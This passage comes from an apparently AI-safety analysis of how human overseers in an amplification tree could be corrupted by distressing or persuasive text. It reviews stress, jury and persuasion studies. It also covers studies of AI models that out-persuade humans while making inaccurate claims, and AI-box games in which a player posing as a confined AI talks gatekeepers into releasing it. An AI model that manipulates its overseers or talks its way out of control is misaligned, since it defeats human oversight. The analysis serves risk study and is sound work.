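In *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary on the pooled results, Dang (2017) argued that the pooled analysis put several tests of inhibition in the wrong category, which would undermine the last two rows of the table. Shields (2017) defended the classification in *Response*, saying it was based on earlier research. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports that stress briefly improved a kind of flexibility that the pooled results suggest it should harm. Stress may affect decisions only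 in some situations. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a second meta-analysis, on choices under uncertainty, which found a significant effect only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy.

Even a modest loss of judgement could matter in a tree that needs very low failure rates. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the quality of a node's work follows a bell curve, and that the node fails only when quality drops below a level it normally falls short of 0.2% of the time. Lowering average quality by 0.3 standard deviations would raise the failure rate to about 0.5%. In the earlier example of three-way voting, repeated rounds made failures rarer only if the initial rate was below about 0.33%. Mild stress at every node could therefore push a tree above that threshold. If the stress affected only a small share of nodes, the overall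 failure rate would hardly change.

### Emotional evidence and verdicts

Courts have long worried that gruesome evidence makes jurors more likely to convict. Psychologists test this by giving people the same case with and without the disturbing material. *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) gave 102 students a murder case with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. It also varied how graphically the text described the injuries.

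*The grim power of grim evidence* (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2007) reports that 8.8% of people who saw no photographs voted to convict, compared with 38.2% of those who saw neutral photographs and 41.2% of those who saw gruesome ones. These percentages match 3, 13 and 14 people in groups of 34, so gruesome photographs produced only one more vote to convict than neutral ones. Most of the difference came from showing any photographs at all, which suggests that gruesomeness had little effect.

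*Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues, which also found slightly more guilty verdicts with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones. The difference was larger when gruesome photographs were compared with no photographs.

Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments to find out which emotions explained the verdicts, and concluded that disgust was the main one. Only three of the six experiments that measured disgust supported this, but those three had better samples. Fear and sadness generally didn't explain the verdicts. Anger did in two experiments, and in one of them convictions were linked to anger at the defendant but not to anger at the crime.

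Simple changes to the material can remove the effect. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* summarises two experiments by Jessica Salerno in which gruesome colour photographs led to more convictions by causing disgust. The same photographs in black and white did not, although they contained nearly all the same information about the injuries.

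Nodes mostly read text, and the evidence that disturbing text changes verdicts is weaker. In Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment, graphic descriptions changed neither the students' emotions nor their verdicts. But in a 2004 experiment that used words alone, 34.4% of mock jurors convicted after gruesome evidence, compared with 13.9% without it. According to Wisconsin Law Journal, that result is less striking because the researchers also varied the facts of the case.

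Experiments on victim impact statements, in which victims or their families describe what a crime did to them, also test the effect of emotional words. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* reports that the statements made no difference in 17 of 24 earlier experiments on the death penalty, but led to harsher sentences in five of seven on other punishments.

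A juror who convicts after seeing a photograph may be responding to real evidence in it about how someone died. Experiments in which emotion changed how people judged unrelated facts are clearer evidence of bias. JD Supra's *Gruesome Injury Photos* describes a civil case about a driver who lost a leg after hitting a guard rail. Some mock jurors saw a photograph of the severed leg and others only read about it. Those who saw it felt more disgust. They also agreed more with the injured side's other evidence and less with the defence's, even where that evidence was unrelated to the injury.

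*Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* reports a similar pattern across three civil cases. Mock jurors who felt more negative towards the defendant were less persuaded by unrelated defence evidence, but still thought they had been impartial. If a parent asks an upset node whether its feelings affected the answer, the node may therefore say no sincerely but wrongly.

This sort of bias could easily spread through a tree. Suppose the overseer at one node reads an account of a crash and has to estimate how often a tram's brakes fail. A vivid description of the victims might make the overseer trust the manufacturer's figures less, even if they are sound. The overseer would then pass on an estimate that looks like the result of ordinary scepticism.

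How strongly people react also depends on who they are and who has suffered. In *White Mock Jurors' Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs*, Phalen, Salerno and colleagues showed a murder trial video to 1,261 White participants. Photographs of the victim's body increased guilty verdicts through anger and disgust when the victim was White or Latina, but not when she was Black. A varied jury might partly balance out such a bias, but copies of one exemplar would all share it.

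Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of their answer, and most of these experiments leave out jury discussion. Van Doorn and colleagues think the influence of emotion is probably stronger in real trials. Discussion might weaken it by encouraging people to reason more carefully, but jurors may also keep their first judgement.

### People who view disturbing material for a living

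Content moderators decide whether violent, sexual or hateful posts may stay on a website. Some develop serious psychological problems. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder. In Kenya, the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya diagnosed the disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in 2024. They had volunteered for assessment and were among 185 people suing over their working conditions. Even if every diagnosis was right, the figures don't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general, because people who join a lawsuit about psychological harm are more likely than other moderators to have suffered it.

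*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed 160 of about 200 moderators at one company about distress and trauma. That is a high response rate, but a survey of current staff misses anyone who has already left because of the work. Company staff also passed on the link, which may have discouraged some people from answering frankly even though the survey was anonymous. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months while they used a programme designed to support them, so they had help that other moderators may lack.

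None of these studies isolates the effect of a single item. A moderator might cope with one terrible video and still be worn down by a thousand. Low pay, pressure to work quickly and insecure contracts could also contribute to the distress. The studies show that the work can do lasting damage, but they provide little evidence about whether a moderator's next decision is wrong.

Support from other people may help. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper about people who deliberately provoke AI systems into producing harmful output, reports that moderators who talked to colleagues had lower distress. Using mental health services wasn't associated with lower distress, perhaps because the people who used them were already worse off. A simulated node who answers and then disappears has no colleagues to talk to unless the tree's designers provide them.

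If the developer repeatedly gives the real person who supplies the training answers the most distressing questions, so that the model learns to handle them, distress can still build up in that person. They may become numb, overcautious or unwilling to continue, and any later answers they supply would then reflect different judgement.

### Conversations with chatbots

Since 2025, clinicians and journalists have reported cases of people developing delusions or going into crisis while using chatbots intensively. These reports are relevant because the harm seems to come from text. In one published case, a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

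OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is over half a million people. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health.

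Neither count measures how many crises chatbots cause. Among hundreds of millions of people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week even if they didn't use a chatbot, and some may turn to one because they are already unwell. The Danish search could miss harm that clinicians didn't record, and it covered only people who were already patients. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots.

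The reported cases also tend to involve conversations that lasted for hours or continued over weeks, in which the chatbot kept agreeing with the person's ideas. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The cases are therefore less relevant to a tree in which each node reads one message and sends back an answer than to one in which a node can exchange messages with an assistant all day, particularly if training has taught the assistant to please.

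### What changes when every copy starts fresh

In HCH, each copy of the person starts from the same state and doesn't remember what the others read. If a tree spreads 1,000 disturbing documents across 1,000 nodes, each copy reads only one, so the gradual wearing down that moderators describe can't happen in that tree.

But nobody gets used to the material either. An experienced moderator may learn to read the summary first, turn off the colour or stop once the decision is clear. Each new copy would have these habits only if the exemplar had learned them before the copying began. Preparing the exemplar is therefore unusually valuable, because every copy benefits. A developer could choose someone who already works calmly with distressing material, such as an emergency doctor, though calmness about injuries might not extend to a thought experiment about torture.

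Copying also makes averages from human studies less informative. An average loss of 0.2 standard deviations could mean that everyone loses a little, or that one person in ten loses two standard deviations and the other nine lose nothing. In the second case, a group of ten different people would contain nine who could correct the badly affected member, but a tree copied from the vulnerable person would contain only badly affected members. The developer would therefore have to test the actual exemplar.

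Voting would still remove most mistakes that differ from copy to copy, but it would magnify an influence that shifts every copy in the same direction. Suppose each copy would normally convict a suspect 45% of the time, and an upsetting description raises this to 55%. If 101 copies vote independently, the chance of a majority for conviction rises from about 16% to about 84%.

Distress is most likely to change a judgement in close cases, since a small effect wouldn't overturn a clear answer. Christiano suggests asking the question again with different details, and treating a strong reaction as only one piece of evidence. Changing the details would work well if the horror came from a detail the question didn't need, but it would help less if every faithful version was equally upsetting.

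The experiments suggest that one short exposure to ordinary disturbing material mildly impairs people's thinking. They lose some working memory and flexibility, and their judgements may shift in a predictable direction, but most can still do the task. The evidence for collapse comes mainly from individual cases, often after long exposure or in people with other risk factors. Researchers can't ethically look for the text that would most distress a particular person, so the experiments don't rule out a sudden collapse like the one in Christiano's example. The experiments also don't cover material written as a personal threat, which might give the reader a reason to obey even if their reasoning stayed intact.

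## How much does persuasive text move people on average?

A text can change a node's answer by giving it reasons, as well as by upsetting it. Findings on how well this kind of persuasion works seem to conflict. Political campaigns barely change how people vote, but a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI model can move someone's view of a policy by ten points or more on a 100-point scale. Both results are averages over many people, whereas an amplification tree copies one person and may ask that person a million different questions.

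### Campaigns and advertisements

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 earlier experiments on American campaigns and added nine new studies. The campaigns tried to win votes with letters, phone calls, doorstep conversations and advertisements. The earlier experiments' results depended heavily on the type of election and the timing.

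| Type of vote and timing of contact | Average effect on support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 points | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 points | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 points | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure (a direct vote on a policy) | 3.23 points | 1.44 to 5.03 |

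Kalla and Broockman restate the 0.13 points as one voter persuaded in 800, which they call "substantively zero". This is a net average, so a campaign that wins over 41 voters in 800 and puts off 40 would get the same result.

For their own studies, they worked with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. The organisation first enrolled voters in a long online survey on many subjects, so they would be less likely to connect the survey with the later visit. In most of the studies, canvassers then delivered either the political message or a placebo message, and the organisation resurveyed the people they had reached. In the experiments measured during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the pooled effect was about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of about two points. The canvassers were evidently able to persuade voters, because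 they had raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia.

Kalla and Broockman argue that one more message adds little close to a general election because voters already know each candidate's party and have heard the arguments from both sides. Persuasion works better when voters have no party label to go by, or when the campaign hasn't started and nobody is arguing back.

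A node is usually in the second position, because it gets an unfamiliar question with no party label and often no opponent to answer the argument it reads. The two- or three-point effects of early contact and ballot measure campaigns are therefore a better guide to nodes than the near-zero effect of late contact. Persuasion does fade. Working America's canvassers raised support by six points in a 2015 election in Washington state, but most of the gain had gone by the time of a survey after the vote. This fading helps a node little, because it has to answer within a day at most, while the message is still fresh.

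In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested whether a small average effect hides large effects in particular circumstances. In each of 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed Americans one or two current campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement for comparison. Altogether they ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people.

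The advertisements moved ratings of the candidates by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effects varied little with whether the advertisement attacked or promoted someone, who had paid for it, or which party the viewer supported. The largest weekly effect on ratings in the intended direction was 0.43 points, according to the paper's *Errata*, and sampling error could account for much of the variation between weeks. In a later field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) studied online advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and again found only a small effect on the vote.

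These experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement on people who had already seen many. Someone reading the first and only argument on an obscure question might react more strongly.

### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks we should expect results like these. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he argues that people would be badly adapted if they believed whatever they were told, since others often gain from misleading them. He reviews experiments suggesting that people check messages against what they already believe, and trust a source more if it seems competent and well-meaning. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he calls these habits "open vigilance", because they let people accept good information as well as reject bad.

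If Mercier is right, most attempts to persuade a careful exemplar of something harmful will fail. But the two checks he describes, comparing a claim with prior beliefs and judging its source, are both weaker inside a tree. A node working on an unfamiliar subject has few beliefs that a false claim could contradict. Answers from below come from copies of the node, which it has every reason to consider competent and well-meaning, and that trust is a disadvantage if a copy has been misled.

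Mercier also allows for failures. According to the Social Science Research Council's description of his book *Not Born Yesterday*, he explains false confessions, wild rumours and quack medicine as "bugs" in mechanisms that otherwise work well. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people can sensibly respond to small social cues without being gullible, but adds that this gives others opportunities to manipulate them. Rare bugs that may matter little in one ordinary life matter more in a large amplification tree.

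### Conversations with AI models

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months. Models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, according to a 2026 experiment cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and everyone rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's position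 compared with people who had no such conversation. For GPT-4o, one of the models, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

A node in a simple tree reads a finished message and can't discuss it. Some people in the same experiments also read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5, so the messages alone must have moved people by about seven points. This is far more than most campaign contact achieves, but changing a vote is much harder than getting someone to agree a little more with a policy they have just read about.

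In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including debaters and canvassers, who competed for large cash prizes. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the conversations were by text, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a model.

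| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | – | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No one in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Those studies included everyone in the table except the canvassers.

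The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

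The AI also changed how much people donated. In a separate study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than people who had discussed something unrelated, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

These effects faded too. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the policies again. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

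### What a shift in attitude measures

A 13-point shift can include reasonable changes of mind as well as corruption. Someone who learns that a tram line carried more passengers than expected ought to become more favourable to trams, and an amplification tree would be useless if its human overseers never changed their minds in response to good evidence. Most of the political positions in these experiments also have no agreed right answer, so the size of a shift doesn't show whether people's judgement got better or worse.

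For an amplification tree, it matters more whether false claims move people as easily as true ones. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated more true than false, but accuracy often fell when persuasiveness rose. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, people moved by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% of claims on average.

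The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After they controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive either. More likely, models made to produce many claims run out of true ones.

This is only partly reassuring, because readers didn't penalise false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These are correlations, and the participants chatted for about 14 minutes and had no particular reason to check the claims.

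A node with a day and a search engine could do much better. But checking 37 claims at ten minutes each would take more than six hours, and a tree in which every node did this would spend most of its time checking. Wen and colleagues' experiment on training for approval is more direct evidence of harm than any of these persuasion studies, because its questions had right answers.

The participants were also volunteers in online studies, and many took part several times. They had little at stake. An exemplar would be more careful, and could have training and warnings that most participants lacked. But participants could stop after two exchanges, while a node is supposed to read what it gets.

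How much a shift matters also depends on where a person starts. A 13-point shift changes the side of someone who starts at 45, but someone who starts at 20 is still opposed at 33. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In a tree, a message that reliably moved the exemplar by 13 points would make either all of the copies change sides or none of them.

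### Why an average leaves the question open

As with distress, very different groups can have the same average. In each group below, a message moves readers by half a point on average.

| How readers respond | Average shift | Readers who move at least 50 points towards the message |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves half a point | 0.5 points | None |
| One in 200 moves 100 points, and the rest don't move | 0.5 points | 1 in 200 |
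| 5% move 50 points towards the message, and 4% move 50 points away | 0.5 points | 1 in 20 |

An election campaign might not care which of these is true, but a developer choosing an exemplar would.

Now suppose that a message completely converts one reader in 10,000, from 0 to 100, and has no effect on anyone else. The average shift is 0.01 points. To detect a difference this small by comparing how two groups vote, an experiment would need this many people in each group:

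n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, 0.0001 as a proportion of votes, and σ is the standard deviation of a vote, which is 0.5 when an election is evenly split. The other two numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment would need about 390 million people per group. Asking people about their views beforehand would reduce that number, but it would still be impractically large. The experiments on campaigns therefore cannot show whether any message converts one reader in 10,000.

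Looking for individual converts would be much more efficient than comparing group averages. If researchers could recognise every conversion, 30,000 readers of one message would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Coppock and colleagues had more participants than that, but spread them over 49 advertisements, so only several hundred people saw each one. They also compared group averages, which can't show whose minds an advertisement changed.

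Kalla and Broockman found some evidence that average effects obscure real differences between voters. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments to find out which kinds of voter its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on those voters. In one state, this gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, according to their research brief. The persuadable groups had been hard to predict. However, the evidence that the targeting worked comes partly from a comparison without random assignment, and Kalla and Broockman warn that such exceptions to the general pattern might be flukes.

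Coppock and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since the effects were similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But they didn't measure personality, interest in politics or how much people enjoy thinking, and they say some combination of message and reader might still produce large effects. Even a thorough study of subgroups could miss a reaction that occurs in one person in 10,000.

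The effect on a tree also depends on whether different messages convert the same people. Suppose each of the 1,111,111 questions in the large tree described earlier contains a message that would convert one person in 10,000. The average shift is 0.01 points whether or not the messages convert the same people. If they do, almost any exemplar would get through the whole tree without being converted, and a developer could detect a vulnerable one with a short test. If each message converts a different set of people, a typical exemplar would be converted at about 111 nodes.

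Those messages would be rare in a real tree unless something selected for them. The 2025 experiments give some idea of how much a little selection adds. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn, or about 3.6 bits of selection pressure. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and slightly less accurate, but leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Tailoring messages to personal details such as people's views, age and politics added less than half a point on average.

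Within ordinary political argument, neither mild selection nor simple tailoring produced anything close to an irresistible message. This is evidence against such messages being common and easy to find. It is weaker evidence about what a search would find if it covered millions of candidates or could test each one on a model of the exemplar. The candidates in these experiments were also all ordinary replies to the same instructions, so they may have varied little.

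To estimate how often text would convert an exemplar, researchers would need to show that person many different texts and record how the answer changes each time. They would have to ask some questions twice with no persuasive text in between, because people's answers drift anyway. The questions would need known answers, so that learning something true didn't count as a failure. Researchers would also have to report every change, because the largest changes matter most and wouldn't be visible in an average.

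The 2026 experiments come closest to this among the studies described here. Excluding the donation study, they include 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, or about four each. The main analysis accounts for some people agreeing more than others in general, but it doesn't estimate how far each person tends to move. The AI's lead over human persuaders, reported for 49 subgroups, was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues have published enough data to reproduce their results, so other researchers may be able to test whether the same people move every time. Four conversations per person could show that some people are generally easier to persuade, but they are far too few to measure how one person would respond to the most persuasive text in 10,000.

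## Is there text that can take control of a careful reader?

Udell thinks such text probably exists, though he gives no example. Natural selection didn't make human brains secure against every possible input. People have also considered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and it would be remarkable if that fraction already included the most powerful ones. The rest probably includes short passages that would immediately change a reader's goals, some of which might even be meaningless strings of characters.

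### How far the existence argument goes

Nobody has proved that a brain is secure, but that doesn't mean it can fail in every way. To hijack a node, a text has to replace the person's goals and still leave them able to write a plausible answer. This is a much more specific failure than confusion, so a person who is easy to confuse may still be hard to hijack. The open vigilance that Mercier describes should also give people some defences.

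AI safety researchers have disagreed about how strong those defences are. In one online exchange, a researcher suggested that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and badly outside it. Another thought this too pessimistic, because explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from those it evolved in, and it helps people notice when their intuitions can't be trusted. The first replied that intuition and reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction, and gave cults and Nazism as possible cases where human manipulators had already got past both.

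Udell's point about unexplored text is arithmetically correct. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁸⁰, or about 10⁴⁰¹, strings of 280 characters. Nearly all are gibberish. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character. At that rate, about 2²⁸⁰, or 10⁸⁴, of the strings would read like English, and people have written almost none of those.

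But the search hasn't been random, because preachers, recruiters, interrogators and con artists have had strong motives to find powerful words for thousands of years. If some paragraph made most readers obey, whoever found it could have become extremely rich or powerful. Nobody seems to have done so, which is decent evidence that no paragraph both works on nearly everyone and is easy for people to think of. It is much weaker evidence against a paragraph that works on one particular person, such as the person an amplification tree copies, because hardly anyone has had a reason to spend years looking for one.

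Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show how common such texts are. Suppose one English-like string in 10³⁰ would convert the exemplar. There would then be about 10⁵⁴ of them, but a tree with a million nodes reading random strings would have only about one chance in 10²⁴ of encountering any. Finding one by random search would take about 100 bits of selection pressure, far more than the 30 bits in a search through a billion candidates. A search that improves its candidates step by step could need far fewer trials, but only if some strings are partly effective and the search can detect which ones. Udell agrees that these texts aren't easy to find. He worries that a system with enough computing power could find them anyway, and the existence argument doesn't show whether it could.

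### Ideological arguments

Udell's first example is political ideology. In the last century, ideological texts and speeches led many people to abandon their old goals, recruit others and suppress competing ideas. He takes this as proof that words can change some people's goals. He doesn't think ideology is a serious threat to a tree, because a developer can choose an exemplar who isn't drawn to bad political arguments, have them work in a calm frame of mind and warn them about attempts to change their values.

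The historical evidence is weaker than it first looks, because people were rarely converted by a text alone. Those who picked up a manifesto were often already angry about something, and then found a movement that shared their views. The person at a node reads alone and answers within a day, with no such movement around them.

However, a tree could supply some of the missing company. Udell doubts that a 280-character message could convert a thoughtful researcher, though he doesn't rule it out. A commenter on his paper pointed out that the first 280 characters don't have to complete the conversion, as long as they lead the reader to ask questions that continue it. A curious person at one node could ask ten subquestions about an argument and get ten answers, each from a copy who had just spent hours on another part of it.

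Some of these conversions would also be improvements. If a tree in 1790 were asked to plan a more profitable sugar plantation, a node who came across a good argument against slavery might refuse to continue, or slant the answer to make the plantation look like a poor investment. The argument would have hijacked that node, and the people running the tree could no longer trust the node's advice on sugar, even though the node would be right about slavery.

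### Threats backed by proof

Udell worries more about credible threats, such as the theorem prover's threat of endless torture. Careful thinking protects against a bad ideological argument, which depends on the reader making a mistake, but not against a threat that is real. A researcher who looks for an error and finds none only becomes more certain that he ought to give in. Intelligence, a level head and advance warning don't obviously help.

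Decision theorists reply that the target should adopt a policy of ignoring threats. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a blackmailer who can predict how a target will respond. The blackmailer targets an agent that would pay, so it is better to build an agent that would refuse. Before observing anything, the target should choose the best rule for responding to whatever it might observe. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) adds that an accurate predictor makes such a rule work like a public promise, and that the rule works better the more accurate the predictor is.

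A simple model shows when refusing pays. Suppose a threatener predicts correctly with probability a whether a target will give in, and threatens only the targets it expects to give in. Giving in costs c, and the threatened harm is h. Someone who always gives in receives a threat with probability a and loses c. Someone who never gives in receives one only by mistake, with probability 1 − a, and loses h if the threatener follows through. Refusing is the better policy when

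(1 − a)h < ac, or h/c < a/(1 − a)

At 99% prediction accuracy, refusing is better as long as the harm is less than 99 times as bad as giving in. At 99.9999%, the limit is about a million times. Endless torture of many copies could exceed any such limit, so unless prediction is perfect, the reply is weakest against the sort of threat Udell describes. But a threatener who can simulate the researcher in detail should be able to predict him almost perfectly, and a perfect predictor would never threaten someone who always refused.

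A commitment to ignore threats must also come early enough to deter them. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) considers players who can take turns binding themselves to a strategy. A player who commits first may be able to deter a threat, but one who commits last can't undo a threat already in place. So a node who decides to ignore threats only after reading one is too late to remove the incentive for making it. The exemplar would have to adopt the policy before the copying began, and the threatener would have to know about it beforehand.

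It also isn't clear that a decent person should refuse every threat. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), the prompts for one experiment instruct a model to ignore empty, impossible or silly threats but to give in to severe and credible ones, such as a threat to a child's immediate safety when the parent can afford to pay. These instructions don't show that giving in is wise, but most parents would probably agree with them. An exemplar chosen for good values may be the sort of person who would sacrifice a research project to protect someone else.

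A node would also have to tell threats from warnings. "The tank will burst unless you close the valve" has the same form as a threat, but nobody will burst the tank to punish you for refusing, so refusing to listen doesn't remove anyone's incentive to make threats. The prover's output might be hard to classify because nobody sent it.

### The AI-box games

The best-known attempts to test whether words alone can overcome a determined person are role-playing games. In March and July 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, played an AI confined to a computer against a "gatekeeper" who could release it. Each game was a text conversation of at least two hours, and the gatekeeper stood to win $10 in the first game and $20 in the second by keeping the AI confined. Both gatekeepers had believed that nothing Yudkowsky could type would persuade them, but both released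 the AI.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had followed strict rules in both games, which barred him from offering real money, making real threats or tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release. After people offered him thousands of dollars, he played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. The gatekeeper he beat in those later games has since said that he had set out to be indifferent to the money and was curious about the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

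Three wins in five games is a surprising record if gatekeepers should never lose. But the rules keep the conversations secret unless both players agree to publish, so outsiders can't check whether the losing gatekeepers changed their minds about the AI, got carried away by the story or wanted to make a point about AI safety. The secrecy is partly meant to stop sceptics from reading a winning argument and insisting that it wouldn't have worked on them. Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

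In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage gives a more detailed account of how to win. He won one of the two games as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. As the AI, he relied on a prepared script and emotional pressure. He advises against playing friends because the AI's player would know too much about them. He doesn't believe any easy trigger works on everyone, but thinks there may be difficult ones that work on particular people. He also says gatekeepers should win by default, and at first he knew of no one else except Yudkowsky who had won as the AI.

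The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage later decided that letting the AI out had been a mistake. He described the time he stayed persuaded as a "phase" that had lasted quite a while. That would be long enough to corrupt a node, because the person there needs to stay persuaded only until they send their answer.

Other players have reported mixed results. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, another gatekeeper gave in. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI's player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A reader of that account suggested answering every argument by saying that it might well be true but the AI was staying in. This should work in the game, where a gatekeeper loses nothing by being stubborn, but not in a tree, because a node who refuses to be moved by anything they read can't do the job. But a gatekeeper also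 has less reason to hold out than a node does, because releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody, while a node's mistake would have real consequences.

The games also gave the persuader at least two hours of live conversation, so he could see which approaches were failing and try others. A message to a node has to work without its writer seeing how the reader reacts.

### Scams, obedience and conversion

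Outside games, short messages get careful people to do harmful things every day. In a 2025 study of phishing training, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system over eight months. The share of people who clicked the link ranged from under 2% for the least effective email to about 31% for the most effective. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked at least one link. Rare failures would be expected to add up the same way in a tree. But the emails didn't change the employees' goals; they briefly misled them into thinking they were reading about things like holiday policy.

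Larger demands usually take more contact. In 2024 the financial columnist Charlotte Cowles described how she had put $50,000 in a shoebox and handed it to a stranger, after hours on the phone with people claiming to be from Amazon, the Federal Trade Commission and the CIA. They knew personal details about her, said her family was in danger and told her not to talk to anyone, including her husband. She was trying to protect her family throughout. The callers used false beliefs, fear and isolation to get her to hand over the money, though someone watching might have thought they had taken control of her. A node is already isolated, unless the tree lets it consult someone who hasn't read the same message.

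Stanley Milgram's experiments are the standard evidence that ordinary people will do terrible things when told to. In the first, published in 1963, 26 of 40 men obeyed an experimenter who told them to keep giving another person electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants and found that 43.6% continued to 450 volts.

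Obedience depended heavily on the setting. Only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end when the experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, a tenth did when two other people refused first, and none did when two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on. Later studies have also made the results look less like blind obedience. Perry and colleagues (2020) found that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. In Burger's partial replication (2009), nobody continued after hearing the experimenter's last and most forceful prompt, which told them they had no choice.

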